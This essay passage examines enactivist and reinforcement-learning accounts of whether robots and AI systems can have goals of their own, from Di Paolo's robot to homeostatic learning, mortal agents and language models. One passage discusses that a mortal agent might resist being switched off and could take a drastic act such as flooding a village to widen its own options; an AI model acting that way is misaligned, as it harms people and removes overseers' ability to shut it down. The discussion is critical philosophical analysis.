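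Ezequiel Di Paolo tried out this idea on a simulated robot in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000). *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010), which builds on his model, describes it as a minimal replication of a human adaptation experiment published by the psychologist Taylor in 1962.

The robot had a light sensor on each side and a neural network that controlled its movements. The robot had to approach a series of lights, which came on one at a time in different places. Each neuron had a target range of activity. Whenever its activity left this range, the connections leading into the neuron changed until the activity returned.

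Di Paolo used artificial evolution to set the connections and the rules by which they changed. He selected robots both for reaching the lights and for keeping their neurons' activity within range. The sensors were the right way round throughout this stage.

Then he swapped them, so that light from the left registered on the right and robots that had approached lights turned away from them. In most cases this also drove the neurons' activity out of range, and the connections began to change. After a long period of failure, robots started approaching the lights again, though according to Froese and Ziemke only some recovered. Robots also adapted when Di Paolo drastically changed the strength of their sensors and motors.

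The robot recovered even though nothing in it recorded that it was failing to reach the lights. Its connections changed only because neurons were too active or not active enough, whereas DQN learns from a score that its engineers supply. Evolution had favoured networks whose activity stayed within range while the robot was approaching lights, so changes that restored this activity could also restore the light-seeking.

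But Froese and Ziemke call the link between stable network activity and light-seeking "largely arbitrary", since a network can also get its activity back into range while the robot goes on avoiding lights.

Di Paolo thought we can say only figuratively that a robot cares about what it is doing. In a 2003 chapter that Froese and Ziemke quote, he wrote that robots with bodies were in many ways a great improvement on earlier AI, but that "something fundamental is still missing".

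Di Paolo's own robot is a good example. A brain cell that fires too much for too long can die. A simulated neuron isn't harmed when its activity leaves its range, and its connections change because the program changes them.

### Why sugar is food

Varela used the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar to explain what a robot lacks. The bacterium swims in a straight line for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off in a new direction. If the concentration of sugar has been rising, it swims for longer before the next tumble, so on the whole it moves towards the sugar.

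A toy boat could follow a chemical trail in the same way, but only the bacterium then breaks the sugar down and uses it to power itself and replace its own parts. Chemically, the sugar is one molecule among others in the water. It is food only for something that has to keep rebuilding itself and can use sugar to do so.

This also explains how a bacterium can go wrong. The biochemist Julius Adler found in the 1960s that bacteria swim towards some sugars they can't digest. Their sensors are working as usual, and no engineer intended them to do anything else, but these sugars won't keep them alive. On the enactivist view, the bacterium is making a mistake by its own standard, while a vacuum cleaner that docks with a full battery goes wrong only by its manufacturer's standard.

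The philosopher Hans Jonas, who influenced enactivism, had made a similar contrast between organisms and machines. He wrote that a feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, but an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". A bacterium, for example, soon falls apart if it stops rebuilding itself, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner stays intact through a year in a cupboard.

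### Autopoiesis, precariousness and adaptivity

In the 1970s Varela and another Chilean biologist, Humberto Maturana, introduced the term *autopoiesis* for the way a living cell is organised. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which in turn keep the network going and separate the system from its surroundings. In a cell, metabolism makes the membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients of metabolism from drifting away. A car factory isn't autopoietic, since it makes cars rather than its own parts.

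Varela later used the broader notion of *autonomy* for any system whose processes depend on one another in a circle and together form a distinct whole. The nervous system might be autonomous in this sense, although it isn't a self-producing cell.

A system is *precarious* if it would break down without its own activity. A candle flame is precarious, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but few people think a flame has goals. Mossio and Bich (2014) argue that an organism has purposes of its own because its activity helps determine the conditions of its existence. They add that this circular process must involve a network of parts that each constrain what happens inside the system and depend on one another, as a heart and lungs do.

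Even autopoiesis doesn't explain how a living system can be doing better or worse, because a system either has it or doesn't. Suppose a cell dies if its store of energy falls to 10 units, and two cells each have 30. One is gaining 5 units a minute and the other is losing 5, so at that rate the second will die in four minutes. Both are still producing themselves, so by this standard alone neither is doing better than the other. The death doesn't count as a failure for the cell either, since by then there is no cell.

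Di Paolo proposed in 2005 that a system also needs *adaptivity*. When an adaptive system nears the limits of what it can survive, it can distinguish changes that take it closer to those limits from changes that take it away, and it can act to reverse the dangerous ones. An adaptive cell that was losing energy would go looking for more, while a cell without adaptivity could stay where it was. A candle flame is not adaptive, because it does nothing to find more wax when its supply is running low.

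Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde drew on these ideas in *Defining Agency* (2009), which gives three conditions for being an agent:

1. *Individuality*: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its own activity, so that an observer doesn't have to decide where it ends.
2. *Interactional asymmetry*: the system itself adjusts how it and its surroundings affect each other. A gull that tilts its wings to stay in a rising current of air does this, but a leaf in the same current doesn't.
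3. *Normativity*: the system makes these adjustments by a standard that comes from its own organisation, so they can succeed or fail.

Di Paolo's robot best meets the asymmetry criterion, since it moves under its own control and alters its responses to light. But the program defines the boundary between the robot and its surroundings, and the standard for its neurons also came from outside the robot.

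### What an engineer would have to build

Froese and Ziemke offer two design principles for enactive AI. An AI system must be able to generate its own identity "at some level of description", and it must actively regulate its interaction with the world in relation to a limit on what it can survive. They think Di Paolo's robot meets only a weak version of the second principle, because somebody else imposed the limit it adjusts itself to.

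Identity is much harder to achieve. An engineer who assembles a robot has already decided what the robot is. Artificial evolution doesn't avoid this problem, since someone still has to specify roughly what sort of individuals will compete. Froese and Ziemke conclude that engineers would have to design an environment in which an agent could form by itself, and they call this the hard problem of enactive AI.

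They expect that solving it would also be useful. The mechanism that restores the neurons in Di Paolo's robot doesn't protect itself, so if something damaged the mechanism, the robot would lose its ability to recover. A system that maintained its whole organisation would maintain its repair mechanism too.

One real robot, EcoBot-II, seems to come a little closer to being alive. It ran on fuel cells in which microbes broke down organic matter to produce electricity. Froese and Ziemke consider a version that could gather enough of this matter to keep foraging. It would be more precarious than a robot that needed only a wall socket, because it would depend on microbes that could die. But Froese and Ziemke deny that it would have a metabolism as organisms do, because although the microbes produce themselves, the robot doesn't produce its own wheels or motors.

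Yet they also suggest that foraging and the microbes keep each other going, since neither would exist without the other. This makes the principle about identity hard to apply. If EcoBot-II generates its own identity under one description but not under another, enactivists need to say which description determines whether its goals are its own. They could reply that a circle of processes can be real even if an observer overlooks it. But circles of this kind are easy to find. For example, a restaurant needs customers to pay the cook, and needs the cook to attract customers.

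### Goals that cost survival

A Pacific salmon swims up a river, spawns and dies. If sugar is good for a bacterium because it keeps the bacterium alive, spawning seems to be bad for the salmon. Yet a salmon that dies without reaching the spawning ground seems to have failed at something. Evolutionary accounts of function can easily explain this failure, because only salmon that spawned left descendants.

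Enactivists could answer that the self-maintaining system here is larger than a single salmon. Immanuel Kant, whom Froese and Ziemke count among the sources of their view, described a tree as producing its species as well as itself. Mossio and Bich consider whether some systems larger than an organism, such as symbioses, have purposes. But if a salmon spawns because its lineage maintains itself, the goal seems to belong to the lineage. The salmon would then be serving something else's goal, as Dennett's survival robot does.

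A better answer is that self-maintenance explains how a system comes to have any goals at all, but not every goal has to help the system survive. A prisoner on hunger strike can want things only because she is a living creature, yet she wants something enough to starve for it. Her case is compatible with Froese and Ziemke's claim that a system must produce its own identity to have goals of its own.

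That deals with the hunger striker, but it weakens the argument against machines. The bacterium made the argument persuasive because its need for sugar directly sets the standard for whether its swimming succeeds. The prisoner's strike, however, may succeed even if it kills her. If a goal can become that independent of survival, enactivists have to explain why it could not have started from something other than the need to survive. Even if every goal so far has come from that need, it doesn't follow that every goal must.

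### From a stake to a reason

On the enactivist account, the bacterium has a goal of its own and a stake in reaching it, but it doesn't follow that the bacterium acts for a reason. A smoker with damaged lungs has a great deal at stake, and there is a reason for her to quit. But if she has never heard that smoking is harmful, she can't quit for that reason.

In 1974 Adler and Wung-Wai Tso reported that *E. coli* exposed to both an attractant and a repellent moved according to which was stronger. That resembles weighing one consideration against another, but to have its own reasons, a bacterium that kept arriving at indigestible sugar would also have to discover that the sugar was useless and stop heading for it. AlphaZero is almost the reverse case, since it can weigh a knight against a checkmate but isn't harmed by losing the game.

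So a stake can explain why something counts in favour of an act without enabling the system to take it into account. Froese and Ziemke don't claim otherwise. They describe their two requirements as necessary but not sufficient for being an agent with a meaningful perspective on the world, and expect others to add to them.

Whether even a bacterium has goals is also disputed. *Living systems* observes that talk of purpose and valuation is usually out of place in explaining nature, and asks whether living things are an exception. It compares the enactivists' answer with the answer from Maturana's autopoietic approach. In the 1970s Maturana and Varela both called living systems purposeless, but Varela later changed his mind. No newly discovered fact about cells separated his later view from his earlier one.

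The step from "the cell falls apart without sugar" to "sugar is good for the cell" is still plausible. Poison is bad for a bacterium regardless of what anyone else wants, whereas rust is bad for a car because somebody wants to drive it. Saying that the bacterium has a perspective or is concerned about its survival is a further step. Froese and Ziemke admit that this claim doesn't follow logically from the facts about metabolism, and think we should judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible.

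Anyone who rejects even the first step, which infers what is good for the cell from what it needs, can't use the bacterium to show what a robot is missing.

### Does the matter have to decay?

Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines has exceptions. Some bacteria survive drought as spores with almost no detectable metabolism and revive years later, and clinics freeze human embryos and thaw them. Dormant spores and frozen embryos exist much as a switched-off robot in a cupboard does. Enactivists can say that a spore isn't an agent until it revives, but then a robot's ability to sit in a cupboard doesn't prevent it from being an agent when it is switched on.

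It also can't be enough that a system might get destroyed. Bourgine and Stewart imagined a robot that must keep driving around on a table without falling off the edge, and they were willing to call it cognitive as long as it met these constraints. Froese and Ziemke object that an experimenter could just as well add the rule that it must stay on one side of the table. Crossing over would then count as failure but make no difference to the robot.

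Falling down the stairs would make a difference to a robot vacuum cleaner, because the fall might smash it. An enactivist can reply that steering away from the edge protects the robot's parts but doesn't produce them. It is less clear why producing parts should matter so much more than protecting them. Imagine an animal whose body never wore out, so that it didn't need to eat, but which fled from anything that could crush it. Being crushed would seem bad for this animal even though it never had to rebuild itself. If so, something can have a stake in what happens to it without constantly decaying, and a vacuum cleaner with a sensor that keeps it from driving down the stairs may have something like a stake too.

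Enactivists also disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be such a system. Varela's broader notion of autonomy suggests it could, because that notion concerns how processes depend on one another, not what they are made of. Froese and Ziemke treat simulations as tools for understanding living things. They warn that an agent may also need particular materials and a particular energy supply, which may matter as much as its organisation.

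Suppose a program contains a thousand blocks of data, and the computer erases any block that another block hasn't rewritten in the past ten seconds. The blocks rewrite one another, so the pattern lasts only as long as it is active. Erasing a block actually destroys it, because the blocks are real states of a real memory, even if they also represent something else. This is a reply to the objection Searle would make, that simulated decay is no more real than simulated milk is drinkable.

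The better objection is that the blocks disappear because of a rule that a programmer could remove. Without that rule the computer would keep them, whereas a cell's proteins break down without anyone's instruction, so the danger to the cell doesn't depend on anybody's choice. But danger that depends on somebody's choice is still danger, as it is for a prisoner whose guards decide each day whether to feed him. The program's weakness may therefore lie less in how its blocks decay than in how little they do to prevent it. They rewrite one another by a fixed routine that doesn't distinguish changes that threaten them from changes that don't.

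### Habits that maintain themselves

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for self-maintenance in behaviour as well as in metabolism. They begin with the functions of organs. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and other organs need it to do so to maintain themselves and the whole body. The state of the rest of the body also determines how fast the heart should pump.

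Unlike Dretske's and Millikan's accounts, this one doesn't rely on evolution or learning to explain where the standard comes from. The replica of a person that forms by chance in a swamp would have a heart with a function from the start, because its other organs would already depend on the blood the heart pumps.

Barandiaran and Rama think habits can have a similar organisation. They compare a habit to a river that deepens its own bed, which then channels the water more firmly. A woman who walks home along a canal every evening finds it more natural to go that way the next time. But they say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, and that something with its own identity appears only when many habits depend on one another. The walk may make the woman hungry for an early supper, which gets her to bed in time to wake up early and walk to work. Each habit can then help or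 harm the others, which gives her behaviour a standard of success beyond keeping her alive.

Within such a web, a goal is a state towards which behaviour tends for a while, and which governs how smaller patterns of movement fit together. Turning a key serves the goal of opening the door, which serves the goal of getting home. Barandiaran and Rama require three things of behaviour directed at a goal:

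1. The system begins an action in relation to the goal.
2. It adjusts the action to disturbances, or tries another way.
3. It ends the action appropriately, by recognising success and moving on, by persisting, or by giving up in a way that makes sense given its other goals.

The vacuum cleaner does something like this when it heads for its dock, steers round a chair and stops when it arrives. But its docking routine would stay in its memory unchanged if it never docked again, while people lose habits that they don't practise. The web of habits has to be the source of goals, as metabolism is for the bacterium, and the vacuum cleaner has no such web.

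Barandiaran and Rama explain how behaviour can go wrong using the A-not-B error, which the psychologist Jean Piaget described. A baby repeatedly finds a toy under one cloth, A. Then she watches someone hide it under another cloth, B, and reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama argue that babies who do this already meet the three requirements, and that the error is a failure of coordination between goals and patterns of movement. The baby makes the familiar reach smoothly, but it no longer serves her goal of getting the toy, so it is a mistake even if no one is there to judge it.

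The proposal accounts for the hunger striker better than an appeal to metabolism does. Years of meetings, friendships and promises may have made her someone who can't accept food from her jailers without giving up most of what she does. The proposal doesn't account for the salmon, because its journey is hardly a way of life it has built up.

It also seems to approve of some habits for the wrong reason. A man who is afraid of leaving the house may work at night, have food delivered and ignore the telephone, and each habit makes the others easier to keep. If acts were judged only by whether they preserved this web of habits, going for a walk with a friend would be a mistake. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that his habits also depend on his body, which is suffering, and that he may have other goals that conflict with staying in. But suppose he is healthy and has no such goals yet, and discovers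 on the walk that he would like a different life. We would then want to say that the walk did him good because it led him to want something new, whether or not it preserved anything.

If habits can supply a standard of success, a robot might be able to have goals of its own without a metabolism. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), Di Paolo asks whether habits could be a form of autonomous identity beyond that of the organism, and returns to his models of robots that adapt to distorted vision. In 2014 Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran described a simulated robot whose patterns of movement grew stronger when it repeated them and faded when it didn't.

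A robot with a large web of such habits could have a standard of success that nobody chose for it, since its designers would not have decided which habits it formed. If the designers rewrote one habit, others that relied on it might break down, whereas changing the vacuum cleaner's docking threshold disturbs nothing else in its program. However, Barandiaran and Rama describe the web of habits as supported by a living body and contributing to it, so they could deny that the robot's habits would be enough without such a body.

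## Learning agents with simulated needs

DQN's engineers chose game points as its reward, whereas food rewards a hungry rat without anyone choosing it. The rat finds the same food much less rewarding after a large meal. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, modeled this effect in reinforcement learning by deriving the reward from the state of the learner's body. They wanted to explain how animals behave, but engineers have since used the method to train simulated animals and robots.

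Keramati and Gutkin also wanted to remove a circularity from theories of learning. These theories say that animals seek reward, but behaviourists define reward as whatever animals seek. Homeostasis avoids this problem because researchers can measure whether an animal's temperature or blood sugar is staying within the range it needs, regardless of what the animal is seeking.

### Reward as a fall in drive

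Each variable the body regulates has a *set point*, its ideal level. *Drive* measures how far the variables are from their set points. The reward for an event is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose an animal has one variable, energy, with a set point of 10, and its drive is the squared distance from 10. Its energy starts at 6, and it eats three identical meals that each add 2 units.

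| Meal | Energy | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 to 8 | 16 to 4 | 12 |
| Second | 8 to 10 | 4 to 0 | 4 |
| Third | 10 to 12 | 0 to 4 | −4 |

The fuller the animal is, the less a meal is worth to it, and the third meal is a punishment.

With several variables, Keramati and Gutkin define drive as

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where h₁ is the level of the first variable and h₁* is its set point. In the example, n is 2 and m is 1. If m is greater than 1 and n is greater still, needs compete with one another. Say n is 4 and m is 2, and an animal is 2 units short of water. If it is well fed, drinking those 2 units reduces its drive from 4 to 0. If it is also 4 units short of energy, the same drink reduces its drive only from about 16.5 to 16, so the reward is about 0.5 instead of 4. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that real needs interfere with each other too, as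 when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

They prove that an agent which gets as much of this reward as possible over time also keeps its body as close to the set points as possible. If γ is the discount factor, as in Q-learning, the total discounted reward works out as

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (the discounted sum of all later drives)

The agent can't change D₀, the drive it starts with, so it can get more reward only by keeping later drives low. The proof requires the discount factor γ to be less than 1. Suppose one animal's energy goes straight from 6 to 10, while another's first falls to 2 and then rises to 10. Without discounting, both earn 16 in total, because the second animal's reward for eating makes up for the earlier penalty for losing energy. With γ = 0.9, the first still earns 16 but the second earns only 9.6.

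Such an agent can also learn to act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents also learned to warm themselves at the cue, because this kept them closer to the set point later.

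The theory also allows an animal to be wrong about what it needs. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what food or drink will do for the body, and calculates the reward from that estimate. Saccharin is rewarding because its taste makes the brain overestimate how much it will help. An animal that works for saccharin is therefore mistaken by the standard of its own body, like the bacteria that swim towards sugar they can't digest.

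### A simulated animal that has to eat

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) used a reward of this kind to train a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorized joints. The animal moved around a walled area containing ten red and ten blue food balls, and it ate a ball by moving its body close to it. It had a level of red nutrient and a level of blue nutrient, each with a set point of 0. The researchers describe these nutrients as "entirely hypothetical".

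In the basic version, each ball raised the matching level by 0.1, and both levels fell by 0.00015 every 0.05-second step. If either level went above 1 or below −1, the animal "died" and the episode ended. Otherwise the episode lasted 60,000 steps, or 50 minutes of simulated time. An animal that began at the set points and ate nothing would die after about five and a half minutes. To keep both levels steady, it had to eat a ball of each colour about every 33 seconds.

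The main part of the reward was 100 times the decrease in the squared distance between the nutrient levels and their set points. Raising a nutrient from −0.3 to −0.2 therefore gave a reward of 5, raising it from −0.1 to 0 gave 1, and raising it from 0 to 0.1 gave −1. The researchers also subtracted small penalties for effort and for leaning. They gave no reward for walking or for approaching food. The animal had to learn to do both from its joint angles, its posture, its nutrient levels and the distances to nearby balls.

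The trained animals regulated their diet over long periods in ways that biologists have observed in real animals. An animal that can get only food with the wrong balance of nutrients must eat too much of one, too little of another, or both. Some animals stop at the point closest to their ideal diet. Others exceed the ideal amount of one nutrient by as much as they fall short on the other, and some regulate one nutrient and ignore the other. Yoshida and colleagues modelled all three patterns with the same reward by changing only the simulated metabolism. To get equal excess and shortfall, for example, they let a surplus of one nutrient make up for a shortage of the other.

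Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, had already compared several ways to compute a reward from the state of the body, and found that rewarding a fall in drive worked best. They point out that the reward can be simple because the body and its surroundings supply the complexity. This is an advantage over a list of separate rewards for walking, turning and eating. It also means that the designers did not specify much of what the animal does.

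### What "intrinsic" means

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) say in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that the method lets an agent learn to meet several needs without a reward system defined outside its body. The reward is calculated inside the simulated animal's body, but that body is a program, and somebody chose its set points, just as DQN's engineers chose the score for its reward.

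Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour as it acts from whether the standard it uses comes from the system itself. An image classifier like AlexNet fails on both counts, because people supply the right answers. A thermostat does somewhat better on evaluation, since it registers how far the room is from the target temperature at each moment. A reinforcement learner can also judge a whole course of action by its results. But Rafiee and Sutton say that its standard still comes from outside, through the reward function. Sutton co-wrote the main textbook on reinforcement learning, so this criticism comes from within the field.

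Roboticists have tried to reduce this dependence with what they call intrinsic motivation, of which the best-known kind is a reward for curiosity. Many researchers reward learning progress, meaning a drop in the agent's prediction errors, because an agent rewarded for the errors themselves might keep watching leaves blow about, which it will never learn to predict. Suppose a robot is learning to predict where a ball will roll, and its average error falls from 10 centimetres to 6, then to 4, and then stays at 4. Its rewards are 4, then 2, then 0, so it moves on to something else.

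"Intrinsic" here usually means that the agent computes the reward internally, without a score for a particular task. Calling a reward intrinsic doesn't establish whose goal it is. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* (2024) calls homeostasis an "intrinsic and obligatory motivation of all living creatures", while *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* calls it a general *extrinsic* motivation for artificial agents. Both papers discuss agents that regulate an internal state.

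Some systems also choose what to work on. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) defines an *autotelic* system as one that can learn to represent, generate, select and pursue its own goals. Such a robot might set itself the goal of stacking three blocks, practise until it succeeds, and then try four. No engineer specified the goal of stacking blocks, so it is a better candidate for a goal of the robot's own than a high score is for DQN.

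An engineer chose the rule the robot uses to select its goals, but people didn't choose their curiosity either. The more serious difficulty is that the robot is no worse off if it never stacks the blocks, whereas an astronomer who became more confused about the sky would probably mind, and would have trouble keeping her job.

### Is a number called energy a need?

The program would run exactly the same if someone renamed the simulated animal's red nutrient "score" and its death "game over". Either way, it contains only a number that falls, a reward that depends on that number and a rule that ends the episode if the number falls too far. The original names make it easy to think of the number as a need. In Yoshida and colleagues' design, starvation doesn't weaken the animal's legs or dull its senses.

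It is also unclear what dies. When the animal's nutrients go out of bounds, the simulator starts another episode with the same neural network in control, and the network can learn from the death. One could say that the individual animal dies, meaning the body whose position and nutrients the simulator was tracking, but the simulator would have replaced that body after 50 minutes even if the animal had eaten well.

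A battery is different because its effects don't depend on its name. If a robot vacuum cleaner runs out of charge, its wheels stop, whatever the charge reading is called in its software. But the robot will work again once it is recharged.

Now suppose that a more sophisticated vacuum cleaner learns its way around a house and stores what it learns only in a memory that needs constant power. If its battery runs flat, the learner that knew the house no longer exists, and the recharged machine has to start again from nothing. This learner therefore needs charge to continue existing, whether or not its reward depends on charge. Its engineers could even give it a reward that conflicted with this need, such as one for staying away from the dock. It would then learn behavior that destroyed it, and there would be a reason to say that the reward was bad for the robot as well as for its owner.

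A candle flame can be destroyed but has no stake in whether it keeps burning, so a stake requires more than being destructible. Unlike the flame, the robot could register its falling charge, compare routes to the dock and set off early when the hall was blocked, so it has something like Di Paolo's adaptivity. Most enactivists would still deny that it has a stake, because it doesn't produce its own parts.

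Rafiee and Sutton leave this question open. They ask whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent would mean maintaining its battery state, the integrity of its hardware or its learned competence. Maintaining learned competence would fit Barandiaran and Rama's idea that habits can sustain one another. Nisioti and colleagues report that many people think digital agents can't manage the flow of matter and energy that keeps them going. The vacuum cleaner manages part of that flow when it docks, but it relies on people for electricity and spare parts.

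### Mortality and care

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building machines out of soft material that can be damaged, to give them something to regulate and protect. A robot with a soft hand that can tear has a use for sensors that detect pressure and cuts, whereas a steel gripper can work without sensing most of what it touches. The tear might matter to the robot, or only to the people who have to mend it, depending on what else the damage does to the robot.

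*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani et al., 2025), which Damasio also co-wrote with nine others, takes the idea further. It argues that an agent needs two features that ordinary simulations mostly leave out. First, the agent has to be part of its environment, so that events can change its sensors, its limbs and the process by which it chooses actions. Second, it has to be mortal, which the paper defines as being able to enter a state from which it can never act again, without an experimenter resetting it. By this standard, the simulated animal isn't mortal, because its death only leads to the next episode.

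They offer practical ways to make simulated agents more vulnerable. Low energy could blur the agent's vision or weaken its joints, damage could remove one of its movements, and wear could corrupt its memory. These changes would answer part of the objection about names, because energy would then affect what the agent could do as well as its reward.

Christov-Moore and colleagues think that a mortal agent will try to increase its *empowerment*, which measures how much its actions can influence the future. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in a given time. A robot that could get to any of 64 places in the next minute would have 6 bits of empowerment. If someone shut it in a cupboard where it could reach only four places, it would have 2 bits. A robot too badly broken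 to move or do anything else can reach only the state it is already in, so it has 0 bits. An agent that keeps its empowerment high will therefore tend to avoid death and situations that leave it few ways to escape death.

They then try to derive care for others from this concern for oneself. Other agents can expand or limit what an agent can do, and a group that cooperates can usually do more than its members could separately. An agent that plans far enough ahead will therefore have reason to protect those it depends on. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent has no fixed boundary between itself and the world. It may come to treat anything it can reliably predict and coordinate with, including another agent, as part of itself, and so look after that agent as it looks after its own limbs.

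The argument explains why a mortal agent might help a useful partner. It is much weaker for someone who can't help in return. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention care for the elderly as a job for such robots, but a bedridden patient with dementia does little to increase a robot's future options and is often hard to predict. A good nurse cares for patients even when they don't increase her options.

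Some of the evidence cited for the derivation also counts against it. In one set of experiments, two agents both had to maintain homeostasis to survive. Agents that could only observe their partner's needs didn't help. They helped only when the partner's deviation from its set points was part of their own drive, so the experimenters had to add the concern for the partner. In another experiment, an agent gave up some of its own freedom of movement to let a "pet" move around more, although nobody had rewarded it for helping. This is better evidence for the derivation, but the agent helped because the pet's states were included among those it represented, which again depended on how the experimenters had set up the problem.

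Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that an agent that wants to persist might resist being switched off. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that an agent used to irreversible losses would be wary of drastic acts. But on their account, an act is drastic to the extent that it narrows the agent's own future. The agent might therefore not be wary of flooding a village to power its data centre, which could be irreversible for the villagers but considerably widen the agent's own options.

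On the question of reasons, the proposal has an advantage over a fixed reward for energy. If a robot could be destroyed, and used a model of itself and its surroundings to avoid this, a weak floorboard ahead would count against going forward because of what would happen to the robot. The robot could take that into account and go round. Whether it would have a goal of its own would still depend on where its drive to persist came from. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that an embodied agent's fundamental drive is to persist, but being breakable isn't enough to give a robot that drive. Engineers would have to build it in or find a way for it to develop.

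In *Growing An Embodied Generative Cognitive Agent*, Lynn, Loyall and Niehaus (2023) adopt, for the sake of argument, the strong position that all goals are refinements of the need to maintain the body. Even an interest in mathematics would then begin with a disturbance in the body and end when the body recovered. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin similarly mention a proposal that people's financial targets work as set points. But one can describe any goal this way. If a prisoner on hunger strike has a set point for justice, homeostasis means only that she wants something she doesn't yet have, and it no longer explains why her goal is her own.

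### Feeling and moral status

Pierce would say that none of these robots has a reason of its own unless it feels something. Feelings also affect how we ought to treat machines. Philosophers call an experience *valenced* if it feels good or bad. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin says the capacity for such experiences is arguably enough to make a being matter morally for its own sake, and may also be necessary.

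Butlin sets aside what makes a state conscious and says that a valenced experience must also pick out something, real or imagined, and motivate an action that treats that thing as good or bad. For example, touching a bruise hurts, and the pain makes you stop. A beautiful view makes you want to go on looking. But if you turn left at a junction out of habit, reaching the junction causes you to turn without your treating it as good or bad. He tentatively adds that a valenced experience feeds into further thinking rather than causing an action directly.

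Butlin gives a reason to doubt that a reward must feel good to a reinforcement learner. In the simplest kind of training, the training program uses the reward to adjust a network's connections only after the network has processed an input and produced an action. The reward makes no difference to how the network processes that input, so it can't produce an experience of the input during that processing. If the simulated animal's network works this way, the fall in drive when the animal eats only changes the network's connections afterwards and doesn't make the animal enjoy the meal. But the animal's nutrient levels are among the network's inputs, so the argument doesn't rule out that some state inside the network evaluates the food ball ahead.

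Some other networks receive past rewards as part of their input and use them to choose later actions, so Butlin's argument doesn't rule out their having experiences caused by reward. AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, has a network that evaluates possible future positions and so affects which moves the program is likely to make. Butlin treats these evaluations as candidates for the right kind of state, even when the program has stopped learning. He thinks DQN's estimates of the value of each action are more like feelings of being motivated to act, because they come at the end of the evaluation and don't feed into further processing. None of this shows that these systems feel anything, since they would also have to be conscious.

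One objection is that nothing can be good or bad for a machine, because only living things that maintain themselves have interests. Butlin replies that animals have good and bad experiences connected with events such as reproduction, which don't help keep the animal alive. A non-living system could copy the internal processes behind those experiences, and he thinks conscious experience depends on such processes.

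The reply shows that a feeling doesn't have to be about survival, but someone can accept that and still hold that a creature has to be alive to feel anything. Butlin's further claim, that a machine could copy the relevant processes, assumes that metabolism isn't one of them. If it is, a computer that copied only the pattern of activity in an animal's brain would leave out something essential. Nobody has yet shown whether metabolism is part of what produces feelings or only keeps the brain running while it produces them.

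If Butlin is right, needs are a poor guide to which machines might have feelings. AlphaGo has no needs, such as an energy level to maintain, yet it contains states that evaluate what may happen next. The vacuum cleaner that would lose its memory if its battery ran flat could have a real need for charge without having any state that feels bad as the battery runs down.

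## Language models without a body

ChatGPT can explain why a hungry person has a reason to eat, although it has never eaten and has no energy level, real or simulated, to maintain. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text. The network turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector, and uses these vectors to estimate how likely each possible next word is. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) give the example of a text that begins "Elephants don't play", where the right continuation is "chess". If the network gives "chess" a low probability, the training program slightly adjusts the network's connections to raise that probability.

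Companies then train the model to be useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says researchers are still deeply divided over whether such a model understands what it reads and writes.

### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. Form is anything we can observe of language, such as ink, sounds or bytes. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention a speaker can use e to convey, and they define understanding as working out i from e. These intentions are usually about something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants her hearer to do something to a window. A model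 trained on text gets many expressions without the intentions that go with them.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

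The octopus does well at small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus has no idea what a coconut is, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. It fails when a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller typed in a similar plea.

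Current models give sensible advice about bears. They have been trained on a great deal of text by people who know about bears, while the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment had read only two people's messages. Bender and Koller could reply that the advice still makes sense only to A, who knows what a stick is. But then the bear adds nothing to their argument, which depends on the octopus being unable to pick out a coconut if someone showed it one. A woman who has been blind from birth can't pick out a rainbow by sight either, yet her word "rainbow" refers to rainbows. Her case shows that a word can refer to something its user couldn't recognise, but not that the octopus's words refer to anything, because she can connect many of her other words to things herself and the octopus can't connect any.

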